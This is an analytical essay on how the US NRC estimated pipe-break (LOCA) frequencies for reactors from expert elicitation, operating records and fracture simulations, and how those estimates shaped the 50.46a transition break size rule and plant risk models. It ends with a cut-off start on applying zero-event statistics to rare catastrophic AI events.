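The two BWR figures differ by less than 20 percent, but how closely they match depends on the convention used for zero events. No BWR had ever had such a break, so the NRC got its "experience" figure by treating the zero as 0.7 of an event, because if 0.7 breaks are expected there is a 50 percent chance of seeing none. Adding half an event, as Galyean did, would have given 3.9 × 10⁻⁴, and a flat prior would have given 7.8 × 10⁻⁴. The record only sets an upper limit of about 2.3 × 10⁻³ at 95 percent confidence.

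The tube rupture estimates are based on eight ruptures. The panelists started from the record of past ruptures, so the match between their estimates and the historical rate shows only that they accepted that rate.

Later experience is a better test, since the NRC recommended using the 25-year estimates for the next 15 years. Sallaberry and colleagues list no tube ruptures after April 2002. US PWRs ran for about 1,120 reactor-years between 2005 and mid-2024. At the panel's mean frequency, that much operation would produce about four ruptures on average, and the chance of seeing none would be under 2 percent. The frequency has probably fallen, most likely because plants replaced their steam generators with ones whose tubes resist cracking better.

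The biggest gap in the table is for other PWR breaks, where the panel's mean is almost five times the recorded frequency. The record contains one such event, at Oconee 3 in November 1991, when a fitting on an instrument line failed. Galyean's count of zero had left it out. Whether it belongs in the count is debatable. *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident Frequencies for the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models* (Eide, Rasmuson and Atwood, 2008) notes that the leak peaked at about 130 gallons per minute but averaged about 80, and that the normal makeup pump kept up with it. The NRC's event database lists the leak as below the 100-gallon-per-minute threshold. The event also falls outside the panel's definition of a LOCA, because normal makeup was enough.

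That one event decides the statistical test. With it, the 95 percent upper limit from the record is 1.9 × 10⁻³, the same as the panel's mean, and the NRC concluded that the difference wasn't significant. Without it, the limit drops to 1.2 × 10⁻³ and the panel's mean is too high. (The NRC only tried the other direction. It added an 80-gallon leak at Catawba 1 in 1986, which raised the limit to 2.5 × 10⁻³.)

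The panelists set their estimates above the historical rate because they expected stress corrosion in nickel-alloy parts, such as control rod drive nozzles, to cause more small breaks than in the past. Since they were predicting a change, an average over past decades can't refute their expectation.

### The 1999 study and the pilot

The next table compares the panel's means with rounded figures from NUREG/CR-5750, both per calendar year. The NRC matched the panel's Category 4, which starts at 7 inches, to the older study's large breaks, which start at 6 inches.

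| Break | NUREG/CR-5750 | Panel | Panel ÷ NUREG/CR-5750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWR small | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 |
| BWR medium | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 |
| BWR large | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.4 |
| PWR small, with tubes | 7.4 × 10⁻³ | 6.6 × 10⁻³ | 0.9 |
| PWR medium | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 21 |
| PWR large | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.4 |

Most of the figures agree within a factor of about four. The NRC attributed the one big exception, medium PWR breaks, mainly to concern about nickel-alloy cracking.

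The agreement on large breaks depends on which of the panel's categories they are matched to and on the table's use of geometric means. Matching large breaks to Category 3, which starts at about 3 inches, makes the panel's PWR figure four times the older one instead of less than half of it. The panel's arithmetic mean for BWR Category 4 is 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, thirteen times the older figure. The two sets of numbers also aren't independent, since Galyean worked on both.

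In the 2002 pilot, the NRC staff's estimates for 35 years ahead were all two to four times the NUREG/CR-5750 frequencies they had started from, excluding steam generator tubes. For medium PWR breaks at the same plant age, the later panel's estimate was 30 times the pilot's. The NRC attributes the difference to the later panel's closer examination of nickel-alloy cracking. Anchoring would also explain why the staff stayed so close to their starting values, and the comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

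### What break-free years can show

Eide and colleagues used later experience to revise the panel's PWR figures, excluding steam generator tubes. They described each frequency with a gamma distribution, which works as if someone had already seen *a* events in *b* years. After *T* more years without a break:

- updated mean = *a* ÷ (*b* + *T*)

From 2004 to 2007, US PWRs ran for a combined 252 reactor-years with no small or medium breaks. The original analysis excluded earlier years because the panelists already knew about them. The last column of the table extends the calculation to 1,000 reactor-years without a break. All frequencies are per reactor-year. The large-break row applies the same formula, although the original analysis did not update that estimate.

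| PWR break | *a* (events) | *b* (years) | Panel's mean | After 252 clean years | After 1,000 clean years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.382 | 195 | 1.96 × 10⁻³ | 8.54 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.20 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Medium | 0.303 | 1,999 | 1.52 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.35 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Large | 0.295 | 109,100 | 2.70 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.70 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.68 × 10⁻⁶ |

Four years without a small break more than halved the estimated frequency of small breaks. That is a large change for such weak evidence, because even at the panel's original rate there was a 61 percent chance of seeing none in that time. The estimate changed so much because the panelists were very unsure of it. The large-break estimate would hardly change even after 1,000 years without a large break.

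The general calculation is simple. To show with 95 percent confidence that a frequency is no higher than *f*, the chance of seeing no breaks at that frequency has to fall to 5 percent, which requires:

- break-free reactor-years = 3.0 ÷ *f*

Sallaberry and colleagues counted about 4,370 reactor-years of US reactor operation through mid-2024. For each frequency, the last column gives the chance of no breaks in that many reactor-years.

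| Frequency per reactor-year | Break-free reactor-years needed | Time for a fleet of 100 | Chance of no breaks in 4,370 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 30 years | 1.3% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 300 years | 65% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 3,000 years | 96% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 30,000 years | 99.6% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 300,000 years | 99.96% |

The panel's mean frequency for PWR Category 5 LOCAs is 2 × 10⁻⁷. A hundred reactors would have to run for 300,000 years to test a frequency of 10⁻⁷. The US record contains no such LOCA, but that result is only 1.04 times as likely at 10⁻⁷ as at 10⁻⁵, so it gives almost no reason to prefer one frequency to the other.

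A single break would be far more informative. At a frequency of 10⁻⁷, the chance of a break in the whole US record is only about 1 in 2,300, so most people would conclude from one that the estimate was wrong. One large break would raise the mean of Eide and colleagues' distribution more than fourfold.

### Simulating the base cases again

In 2008 the NRC planned to check its results with a fracture-mechanics code called PRO-LOCA, but the 2025 study used a different one, xLPR (Extremely Low Probability of Rupture). The NRC developed xLPR jointly with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and released it in 2020, according to Nellis and Homiack's *Applications of the Extremely Low Probability of Rupture (xLPR) Code* (2023). The code works much like Harris's PRAISE.

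Sallaberry and colleagues simulated welds over 80 years in the PWR hot leg, the PWR surge line, and the 28-inch and 12-inch BWR recirculation pipes. They modeled only stress corrosion, because earlier work had found fatigue less important. They concluded that the results fell within or below the range of the 2008 base cases.

For the hot leg this is a very easy test to pass, because the four base-case analysts' Category 1 frequencies differed by a factor of about 40,000. The simulation also produced no hot-leg breaks at all once the analysts assumed that the plant would respond to leaks above 1 gallon per minute. With no breaks to count, they could only calculate an upper limit:

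1. The code calculated that 1.75 percent of such welds would start to crack within 80 years.
2. The team simulated only welds that crack. Its 5,000 cracked welds therefore stood for 5,000 ÷ 0.0175, or about 286,000 welds.
3. With no breaks among *n* welds, the 95 percent upper limit on the probability of a break is 3 ÷ *n*, or 1.05 × 10⁻⁵.
4. Dividing by 25 years gives an upper limit of 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ per year.

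This limit mostly reflects the number of welds simulated. When the team switched to a more typical pattern of welding stress, again no weld broke, but fewer cracked, so each simulated crack represented more welds and the limit fell to 8.1 × 10⁻⁸. The limit is the same for every size of break, so it is of little use for checking Category 6, for which the panelists' hot-leg answers average 3.2 × 10⁻⁹. Lowering the first limit to 10⁻⁹ would take about 420 times as many simulated welds, or about nine days of computing at the team's figure of half an hour per 5,000 welds. The team judged that more runs weren't needed.

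In the surge line, the first simulated Category 1 break came at around 35 years, and larger breaks at around 75. At 60 years, the Category 1 frequency was below the 2008 range.

The BWR results come from very few breaks. In the 28-inch pipe, a Category 1 frequency of 6.7 × 10⁻⁶, averaged over 60 years, corresponds to two broken welds out of 5,000, and the 12-inch figure of 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ corresponds to five. For both pipes, the team assumed that every weld had a crack from the first day because it had no suitable model of how these cracks start. Some of the 12-inch welds broke immediately, which the team calls "likely to be non-physical".

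Leak detection greatly affects the results. Without it or inspection, every simulated 12-inch weld had a Category 1 break within ten years. The analysts counted a break as prevented if the leak had passed 5 gallons per minute at least one time step (one month) before the break. Real plants can detect such leaks much sooner, but the calculation doesn't account for a plant misreading a leak or delaying the repair. For this pipe, such lapses could easily matter more than anything in the crack model.

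xLPR also doesn't help much in checking how quickly breaks become rarer as they get bigger. In these simulations a pipe breaks completely before its leak reaches 25,000 gallons per minute, so the team used one result, complete rupture, for Categories 4, 5 and 6. In *Updates to Example xLPR LOCA Frequency Estimates*, Homiack, Nellis and colleagues (2023) had already found only small differences between the probabilities of different break sizes at a PWR outlet nozzle. The panelists' combined estimates for the hot leg fall by a factor of about 130 between Category 1 and Category 6. If a badly leaking weld soon breaks completely, as it does in xLPR, the panel's curve is too steep. Simulations that include leak detection haven't produced enough breaks to show whether it is.

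### Updating the precursor rates

The other half of the 2025 study covers pipes more than 6 inches across and uses US experience from 2005 to mid-2024. Sallaberry and colleagues found that the frequencies for Categories 4 to 6 had fallen by at least an order of magnitude since 2008. They credited better materials, water chemistry, stress-relieving treatments and more inspection.

They multiplied the rate of precursors (cracks and leaks) by a conditional failure probability, the chance that a precursor becomes a break of a given size, as Lydell had done twenty years earlier.

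The high-pressure coolant injection pipes of a BWR, which are 10 inches across, show how it works for Category 4:

1. Plants had recorded one cracked or leaking weld in this system's pipes of 6 to 10 inches before 2005 and none afterward. The updated mean precursor rate is 6.18 × 10⁻⁶ per weld per year.
2. A typical plant has 20 of these welds, which gives 1.24 × 10⁻⁴ precursors per plant per year.
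3. The mean probability that a precursor becomes a Category 4 break is 1.67 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 6,000. The authors took this figure from the recirculation pipes.
4. The product is 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ per year, or one break in about 48 million years at a single plant.

Doing the same for all the BWR welds in the study's tables gives a Category 4 total of about 4 × 10⁻⁷. The figure for BWR pipes in the 2008 results is 6.9 × 10⁻⁶.

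BWRs had 648 precursors in these pipes up to 2004 and have had 28 since then. The rate per reactor-year fell by a factor of 16.

The number of PWR precursors instead rose from two to eight, although the second period was shorter. For the Westinghouse plants analyzed, this is about a fivefold rise per reactor-year. Some of the rise must come from plants looking harder for cracks after the 2000 leak at V.C. Summer, a plant in South Carolina. Still, the falling break frequencies alone don't show that PWR precursors increased.

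The hot-leg calculation counts only cracks that went all the way through the wall. Before 2005, Westinghouse plants worldwide had one such crack, at V.C. Summer, in 7,163 weld-years, which gives a rate of 1.40 × 10⁻⁴ per weld-year. US plants then had none in 3,371 weld-years, and the updated rate is 1.28 × 10⁻⁵ per weld-year, about one-eleventh of the earlier rate.

That drop is too large for the evidence. The old rate predicts about half a leak in 3,371 weld-years, which gives a 62 percent chance of seeing none. With the prior the paper describes, which counts as half an event, the rate should only have halved, to about 7 × 10⁻⁵. A much broader lognormal prior, with a 95th percentile 100 times its median as the paper used for the BWR pipes, lowers the rate about eightfold, which is closer to the published figure. So most of the improvement at this weld comes from the choice of prior.

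Counting partial cracks reverses the result. The study lists four cracks of any depth at these nozzles before 2005, including the leak, and six at US plants since then, so the rate per weld-year roughly tripled. The newer cracks were shallow, at most 24 percent of the way through the wall, and inspection is meant to find cracks early. But they are still precursors under the study's general definition, which includes any degradation that requires repair.

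The Category 1 frequency for control rod drive nozzles fell even more, by a factor of 300, from 2.3 × 10⁻³ to 7.7 × 10⁻⁶. The authors assumed that the remedies had been fully effective and that no nozzle had failed since 2004, but their own chart shows dozens of failed nozzles since then, all at nine US reactors. The new figure may suit a plant that has replaced its vessel head with one that uses resistant materials, but it isn't an average for a fleet that includes those nine reactors.

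### What the new data could not revise

No pipe more than 6 inches across had broken, so the authors needed another source for the probability that a precursor becomes a break. They worked it out from the panel's answers:

- conditional failure probability = 2008 break frequency ÷ 2004 precursor rate

(They divided medians.) Multiplying this by the new precursor rate gives:

- updated break frequency = 2008 break frequency × (new precursor rate ÷ 2004 precursor rate)

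The new data change only the ratio in parentheses. If precursors in a pipe become ten times rarer, the estimated frequency of every size of break in that pipe also falls by a factor of ten. If the panel's Category 5 frequency was a hundred times too high or too low, the updated one is wrong by the same factor. The update adds twenty years of experience but keeps the 2004 estimate of the chance that a crack or leak becomes a large break, which is the least certain part.

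The authors assume that the old conditional probabilities still hold, but the remedies may have raised or lowered them. A layer of weld metal over a joint makes the joint harder to break, which would lower the probability. Slowing a crack's growth through the wall, however, can give it time to spread around the pipe first, which could raise the probability. The authors point out this effect in their discussion of xLPR, and Wilkowski had warned the panel about this kind of crack.

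Part of the order-of-magnitude fall may also come from the order in which the answers were averaged and added. The paper takes the geometric mean of the panelists' answers for each pipe system, builds plant totals from the results, and compares these with the 2008 totals. In 2008 the NRC had totaled each panelist's answers first and then taken the geometric mean. Suppose one expert gives pipe A a frequency of 10⁻⁶ and pipe B 10⁻¹⁰, and a second expert gives the reverse. Each expert's total is about 10⁻⁶, so the geometric mean of the totals is also about 10⁻⁶. The geometric mean for each pipe is 10⁻⁸, and these add up to only 2 × 10⁻⁸, which is fifty times lower with no new data. The real effect is probably much smaller, but the paper doesn't give a 2004 total calculated in the new way, which a fair comparison would need.

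The study also contains numerical errors. The published frequencies for all four base-case welds imply the same conditional probabilities, but the study lists higher probabilities for the surge line and the recirculation pipes. With the listed values, the Category 4 frequency for a 28-inch recirculation weld would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, not 5.0 × 10⁻⁹.

### How independent the new checks are

Sallaberry and colleagues compared their two methods for Category 1 breaks at 60 years, per weld per year:

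| Weld | xLPR | Service data | xLPR ÷ service data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWR hot leg | below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | unknown |
| PWR surge line | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 |
| BWR 28-inch | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 55 |
| BWR 12-inch | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 380 |

They regard the PWR results as equivalent. But for the hot leg they compare an estimate with an upper limit, so any lower frequency would have agreed just as well. The methods agree only for the surge line. They attribute the BWR gaps to different assumptions, since the simulation used Harris's high loads and untreated welds while the service data came from treated welds. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by rerunning the simulation with matching assumptions.

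Several people involved in the reexamination had also worked on the original study. Lydell, one of the five authors, was on the 2003 panel, and his base-case calculations supplied the 2004 precursor rates. Robert Tregoning, who had run the elicitation, commented on both the planning and the results. Another author, Frederick Brust, had written an earlier study of weld repairs with the panelist Gery Wilkowski. To check Lydell's influence, the authors removed his estimates from the panel's hot-leg average, which changed the mean conditional probabilities by less than 15 percent in most categories. Even so, the overlap makes the reexamination closer to an update by the original team than to an outside test.

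The industry had meanwhile done its own study, EPRI's *Materials Reliability Program* (2024), which applied xLPR to PWR pipes. It found no ruptures in any base case once it allowed for either inspection or leak detection. Three variant cases produced ruptures, under assumptions that EPRI considers unrepresentative of current plants. EPRI also calculated the time between a detectable leak and a LOCA. For some components, no LOCA occurred in the simulations. For others, the time was at least 19 months, or the LOCA scenarios had a frequency of around 10⁻¹² per year when EPRI allowed for inspection.

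The NRC staff reviewed that work in *Safety Evaluation for a Topical Report* (2026), dated 29 April, and the agency released the final package in May as *Issuance of Final Safety Evaluation for EPRI Technical Report 3002023895* (2026). EPRI had calculated an annual frequency by dividing the probability of rupture within 80 years by 80. It used complete rupture to represent any large break because xLPR doesn't recalculate the leak rate in the step when a pipe breaks. In one case, counting large leaks alone would have made the frequency 17 percent lower. The staff accepted the substitution for the main coolant loop.

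The staff also examined how EPRI modeled the start of cracking. EPRI had fitted this part of its model to cracks found in plants, making choices that favored early cracking. For example, it counted every suspicious ultrasonic signal as a stress corrosion crack and left out inspections that found nothing. The model is therefore conservative about how soon welds crack, but the fit doesn't test how often a cracked weld goes on to break.

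The review covered only the main loop pipes, and EPRI agreed that any other use would need separate approval. Many of the simulations came from two earlier xLPR reports by Sallaberry and colleagues, so the industry's study and the NRC's share a code, a contractor's earlier work and some runs.

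## Using the estimates in regulation and plant risk models

To write the new rule, the NRC staff needed a single transition break size for each reactor type, although the panel's estimates for large breaks differed by orders of magnitude. The staff found the break size at one fixed frequency under several interpretations of the results, then chose a nearby larger pipe size. Analysts who build plant risk models needed the frequencies themselves, and they took noticeably different values from the study.

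### What depended on the boundary

The NRC's *Risk-Informed Changes to Loss-of-Coolant Accident Technical Requirements* (2005) proposed a new section, 10 CFR 50.46a, which operating plants could adopt voluntarily. For breaks up to the transition break size, the existing analysis rules would still apply, so an owner would have to assume that outside power fails along with the pipe, that the worst possible single equipment failure also occurs, and that only the safety systems are available to respond.

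For larger breaks, the owner could drop the first two assumptions, count on any equipment with a record of being available, and use an analysis method that the NRC hadn't approved in advance. The owner would still have to show that the plant could cope with every break, up to a complete break of the largest pipe.

Under these less strict rules, owners could start emergency diesel generators more slowly, take some water tanks out of service or raise the reactor's power. Some changes might improve safety by making the equipment better suited to smaller, more likely breaks. Others, such as raising power, could increase risk, so the proposal also limited how much risk a plant's changes could add.

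If the boundary was too low, fairly plausible breaks would get the weaker analysis, but if it was too high, the rule would give owners little relief.

### Reading a size off the curve

The staff started from a frequency of one break per 100,000 reactor-years, or 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. They found the break size at which the panel's combined estimate fell to that level, using both the mean and the 95th percentile, and both geometric and arithmetic averaging of the panelists. These are the equivalent diameters they reported:

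| Reactor type | Size at which the mean is 10⁻⁵ | Size at which the 95th percentile is 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| PWR | 4 to 7 inches | 6 to 10 inches |
| BWR | 6 to 14 inches | 13 to 20 inches |

The NRC preferred the 95th percentile because expert opinion doesn't carry the same weight as actual failure data.

The PWR sizes can be checked against the figures published in 2008. If the curve between two known points is a straight line on logarithmic scales, then:

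- *b* = ln(*f*₁ ÷ *f*₂) ÷ ln(*d*₂ ÷ *d*₁)
- size at 10⁻⁵ = *d*₁ × (*f*₁ ÷ 10⁻⁵)^(1/*b*)

Here *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the frequencies at diameters *d*₁ and *d*₂. With geometric averaging, the mean is 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ at 3 inches and 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ at 7 inches, so *b* is 2.72 and the size is 3 × 1.6^(1/2.72), or 3.6 inches. The other readings work the same way:

| PWR reading | Frequency at 3 inches | Size from the 2008 figures | NRC's size in 2005 |
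|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, mean | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.6 inches | 4 inches |
| Geometric, 95th percentile | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.8 inches | 6 inches |
| Arithmetic, mean | 7.3 × 10⁻⁵ | about 7 inches | 7 inches |
| Arithmetic, 95th percentile | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | about 12 inches | 10 inches |

(The NRC gave only the ends of each range, and the last column assigns the lower ends to geometric averaging. The arithmetic sizes are rougher because they come from points at 3 and 14 inches. The staff used draft results, so an exact match isn't expected.)

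Switching from geometric to arithmetic averaging doubles the break size, but it raises the frequencies much more, by a factor of almost five at 3 inches and more than ten at 14 inches. The size changes less because the curve is steep, so a tenfold error in frequency changes the size by a factor of only about 2.3. Still, a regulator who took the size directly from the curve could have chosen anything from 4 to 12 inches, depending on the averaging rule and the percentile.

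### How pipe sizes settled the choice

The staff defined the transition break size as the flow area of the largest pipe attached to a PWR's main coolant loop, rather than using any of these sizes directly. The largest attached pipes, such as the surge line, have inside diameters of about 10.1 to 11.2 inches. The boundary therefore falls between these pipes and the main loop pipes, which are around 30 inches across, have much thicker walls, and were considered much less likely to break by the panel.

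All the PWR sizes in the staff's range, 4 to 10 inches, are below that boundary, so the choice of averaging rule didn't change the decision. Geometric averaging alone, however, could have justified a smaller size.

For BWRs, the staff chose the larger of the feedwater and residual heat removal pipes inside the containment building, which gave a diameter of about 20 inches. The panel's estimated frequencies also fell sharply for breaks larger than 18 to 20 inches.

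The staff's margins beyond the most conservative estimate were very small. The BWR size was about equal to the top of the staff's range, and the PWR size exceeded it by about an inch at most. George Apostolakis, who chaired the 2007 hearing, told a new member of the advisory committee that the staff had added margins beyond that estimate, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission transcript.

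With the 2008 figures, the PWR estimate exceeds the threshold only on the most cautious measure, the 95th percentile under arithmetic averaging. For openings larger than 10.1 inches, arithmetic averaging gives a mean of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and a 95th percentile of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. Geometric averaging gives a mean of about 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a 95th percentile of 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, both well below the threshold.

The staff also had to decide whether to count one end of a severed pipe or both. A 10.1-inch pipe losing water from both ends is equivalent to a single opening about 14 inches across. They counted one end, reasoning that in a surge line break, water lost from the hot-leg side affects core cooling far more than water lost from the other side.

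The staff also considered a smaller boundary for the cold legs, where damage should progress more slowly. The panel's answers showed lower frequencies there, but not in enough detail to support a specific size, so the staff kept one size for the hot and cold legs.

### Causes the panel had left out

The panel had estimated only breaks from aging and damage in normal operation. The staff considered three other causes:

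- Valves that stick open and seals that blow out cause leaks, but these are smaller than the transition break size.
- Cranes could drop heavy loads on the coolant pipes, but plants do most heavy lifting during refueling, when the system isn't under pressure. Concrete walls and shields also protect the pipes.
- Earthquakes could break pipes, especially cracked ones. The staff hadn't finished studying this when the proposal came out.

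The NRC said it had raised the transition break size to allow for these causes and for uncertainty in the panel's estimates, but it didn't specify how many inches were for each, so the same small margin has to cover all of them.

Earthquakes were the hardest to dismiss because earlier studies hadn't explicitly considered damaged pipes. In July 2005 the Commission told the staff to address the effects of very large earthquakes on such pipes. The staff posted a first report, *Seismic Considerations for the Transition Break Size*, that December and published the final version as NUREG-1903 in 2008.

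The study drew on operating experience, risk assessments and models, and covered both sound and degraded pipes. In the operating experience, no large power plant pipe had failed catastrophically in earthquakes with peak ground accelerations between 0.2 and 0.5 g (g is the acceleration of gravity). But degradation could make such failures more frequent, according to the proposal.

The effect of earthquakes on break frequency depends on the local earthquake hazard and the plant's layout, so a generic study can't settle the question for every plant. The 2005 proposal therefore raised the possibility that each owner would have to show that earthquakes add very little to the frequency of breaks above the boundary. For some plants, low expected stresses might be enough to show this, while others might need detailed calculations or stricter inspections.

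The averaging rule matters more here than it did for choosing the pipe. Suppose the rate at which earthquakes break large pipes at a particular PWR is 7 × 10⁻⁶ per year. Adding the panel's estimate gives a total of 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ per year with the geometric mean and 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ with the arithmetic mean, and only the second total is above the threshold.

The rule could also lead to plant changes that undermine its own basis. The panel had assumed that plants would keep running as they had before, but the rule would make some changes easier, including raising a reactor's power. The NRC said it would expect owners to explain why the resulting higher flow and vibration wouldn't make breaks significantly more frequent.

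The agency planned to re-evaluate the frequencies periodically. If they rose significantly, it could change the boundary and make owners undo their modifications. It could do so without the justification normally needed under its "backfit" rule to impose new requirements on existing plants. The agency chose a fairly large boundary size partly to make such a reversal less likely.

### The first rule stalls

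The advisory committee reviewed a draft final rule in the fall of 2006 and recommended that the NRC not issue it in that form. According to the NRC's *Risk-Informed Changes to Loss-of-Coolant Accident Technical Requirements* (2009), the committee mainly wanted more "defense in depth" (independent layers of protection in case one fails) for large breaks. This was a reasonable way to deal with the uncertainty, since extra protection helps even if the frequency estimates are wrong.

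In August 2007 the Commission agreed to strengthen the protection, without specifying how, and lowered the rule's priority from high to medium. The staff changed the text so much that the agency published the whole proposal again for comment in August 2009. The staff sent a new draft final rule to the Commission in 2010.

That rule never took effect. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) still used the number 50.46a for an unrelated section on systems that vent gas from the reactor coolant system.

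### Why the NRC revived it for new fuel

The idea came back because of a problem with fuel. Plant owners want to use uranium enriched above the current standard of 5 percent uranium-235, up to about 10 percent, and to get more energy out of each fuel rod before replacing it. The energy extracted per ton of fuel is called burnup.

At high enough burnup, fuel pellets can break into fine fragments during a LOCA. The cladding can also overheat, balloon and burst, letting fragments escape into the cooling water. The regulators who wrote the 1974 rule had expected the fuel to stay inside the cladding. In a 2006 test in Norway, at a burnup well above today's limit, more than 40 percent of the fuel in the rod segment was almost powder.

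The NRC's 2026 proposal addresses this with a new version of 50.46a. Owners would analyze the largest breaks as "beyond-design-basis" events, with more realistic assumptions. The agency expects the extra margin to eliminate or greatly reduce the calculated escape of fuel. Adoption would again be voluntary.

Less cautious assumptions change the calculation but not how the fuel would behave in a real break, so the case for using them still depends on large breaks being rare. The panel's estimates therefore matter to the new rule as well. The NRC commissioned the 2025 reexamination by Sallaberry and colleagues to check whether the transition break size still applied. They estimated lower frequencies for large breaks, which supports the boundary, although they took the chance of a crack becoming a break from the original panel. According to an NRC hearing transcript, the agency has also drafted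 a guide, DG-1428, on whether the boundary applies at a particular plant.

Idaho National Laboratory (2026) described the stable growth of cracks in ductile pipe steel as fundamentally incompatible with an instantaneous complete break, and put the frequency of such breaks far below 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. The operating record is too short to confirm that figure. The laboratory counted 4,880 reactor-years in the United States and 2,505 in France. With no such breaks in either country, the 95 percent upper limit is about 4 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, so the claim rests on knowledge of materials and on models.

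### Status in late 2026

The NRC merged the enriched-fuel rule into a much broader overhaul of reactor licensing under Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The NRC's February schedule, *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), listed the proposal for 20 April and the final rule for 23 November. The agency released the proposal on 1 July, with a 45-day comment period to follow its publication in the Federal Register (Nuclear News, *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*, 2026).

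The overhaul was still a proposal in late October. gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, reported on 28 October that a different rule was the first major change to reactor regulations finalized under the order. No US plant could yet use a transition break size under 50.46a at that point, more than twenty years after the panel gave its estimates.

### Different frequencies in plant risk models

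The NRC's own risk models of US plants, called standardized plant analysis risk (SPAR) models, require separate frequencies for small, medium and large breaks. Eide and colleagues derived these frequencies from the panel's results in two new ways and compared them with the figures already in the models, which came from NUREG/CR-6928, a 2007 study that Eide also led.

NUREG/CR-6928 used a draft of the panel's results for everything except small PWR breaks, for which it used operating experience. The two new methods used the final geometric-mean results and differed only in the boundaries between break sizes. One used average boundaries from a sample of plants' own risk studies, which put large PWR breaks above 6 inches. The other used the panel's boundaries, which put large PWR breaks above 3 inches. The table gives mean frequencies in breaks per million years of reactor operation, excluding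 breaks in steam generator tubes.

| Break | NUREG/CR-6928 | Plants' boundaries | Panel's boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWR small | 500 | 601 | 578 |
| BWR medium | 104 | 110 | 112 |
| BWR large | 6.8 | 10.7 | 32 |
| PWR small | 577 | 854 | 761 |
| PWR medium | 510 | 135 | 326 |
| PWR large | 1.3 | 2.7 | 18 |

The highest estimate of the frequency of large PWR breaks is thirteen times the lowest. But the three PWR totals all fall between about 990 and 1,100, so most of the difference comes from how the methods divide breaks among the classes. Frequency falls steeply with break size, so even a small shift in a class boundary matters. Moving the boundary between small and medium PWR breaks from 1⅝ inches to 2 inches cuts the frequency of all breaks above it by a factor of three.

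Either boundary can be used if the frequency and the cooling failure probability cover the same breaks. Combining a frequency for breaks above 3 inches with a failure probability calculated for breaks above 6 inches is an error, because the 3-inch class includes many milder breaks that a plant's cooling systems may handle more easily. In a plant model that assumes cooling fails once in a thousand large breaks, the 3-inch frequency gives 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ core damage events per year and the 6-inch frequency gives 2.7 × 10⁻⁹.

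The BWR column for the plants' boundaries seems to contain a mistake of this kind. Eide and colleagues put those boundaries at 1 and 5 inches, and their calculation gives 412 small, 296 medium and 15 large breaks per million years. But the figures in their final comparison match the PWR boundaries of 2 and 6 inches. The medium frequency in that comparison is therefore too low by a factor of almost three for breaks of 1 to 5 inches.

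Eide and colleagues gave each mean a gamma distribution that matches the mean and the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median, but doesn't preserve all of the panel's information. For PWR breaks above 6 inches, the fitted 5th percentile is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, while interpolating the panel's own 5th percentiles gives about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, a hundred times higher. The difference hardly affects average risk, but it would mislead anyone who used the low end of the fitted distribution to describe what the panel believed.

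They also treated the uncertainties for different break sizes as independent, although an expert who is too pessimistic about small breaks may well be too pessimistic about medium ones. The NRC's analysis of the panel's answers had assumed that errors for different components rise and fall together.

### Who should choose the numbers

One objection to how the NRC published its results is that users will copy the means into their models without the ranges and conditions. The figure of 2.7 large PWR breaks per million years is a geometric average of experts' means for a typical plant after 25 years, without earthquakes or large power increases, but users could mistake it for an ordinary failure rate. Arithmetic averaging gives roughly 17 per million years for the same break sizes.

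The NRC considers users best placed to choose among the estimates because they know their own applications. The transition break size supports this view. The staff who chose it needed a boundary that would remain defensible under different interpretations of the estimates, and a single recommended number would have been less useful to them.

The NRC's position is harder to defend for the SPAR models. Eide and colleagues chose geometric averaging to get values near the middle of expert opinion, but a risk model needs an expected frequency, which favors the arithmetic mean. Their choice would also affect every plant model that used the standard inputs, and the people using those models might never read the original study.

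The NRC could have stated which results suit which purpose and still left the choice to users. Without that guidance, an analyst can run the plant model once with 2.7 large breaks per million years and once with 17, and see whether the conclusion changes.

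## Applying the method to rare catastrophic AI events

No AI system is known to have caused a catastrophe on the scale of, say, 100,000 deaths, so estimating how likely one is poses the same problem the NRC faced with large pipe breaks. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) cite nuclear practice as a reason to ask experts for probabilities and combine their answers by simulation. But the pipe panel could start from reactor-years, recorded cracks and a theory of how cracks grow, and AI has only partial counterparts to these.

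Most of the work so far concerns large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can write code and answer technical questions. An LLM that carries out long computer tasks by itself is called an agent.

### Choosing a unit of exposure

An estimate from zero events needs something to divide by. For AI it could be company-years, model-years or agent sessions. Suppose ten companies have built advanced AI for four years, the number of models in service has risen from 10 to 20, 30 and 40, and agent sessions have grown tenfold each year, from one million to one billion. (These figures are invented.) With the Jeffreys prior, the mean rate is half an event divided by past exposure, so:

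- expected catastrophes next year = ½ × next year's exposure ÷ all past exposure

| Unit | Past exposure | Rate per unit | Next year's exposure | Expected catastrophes next year |
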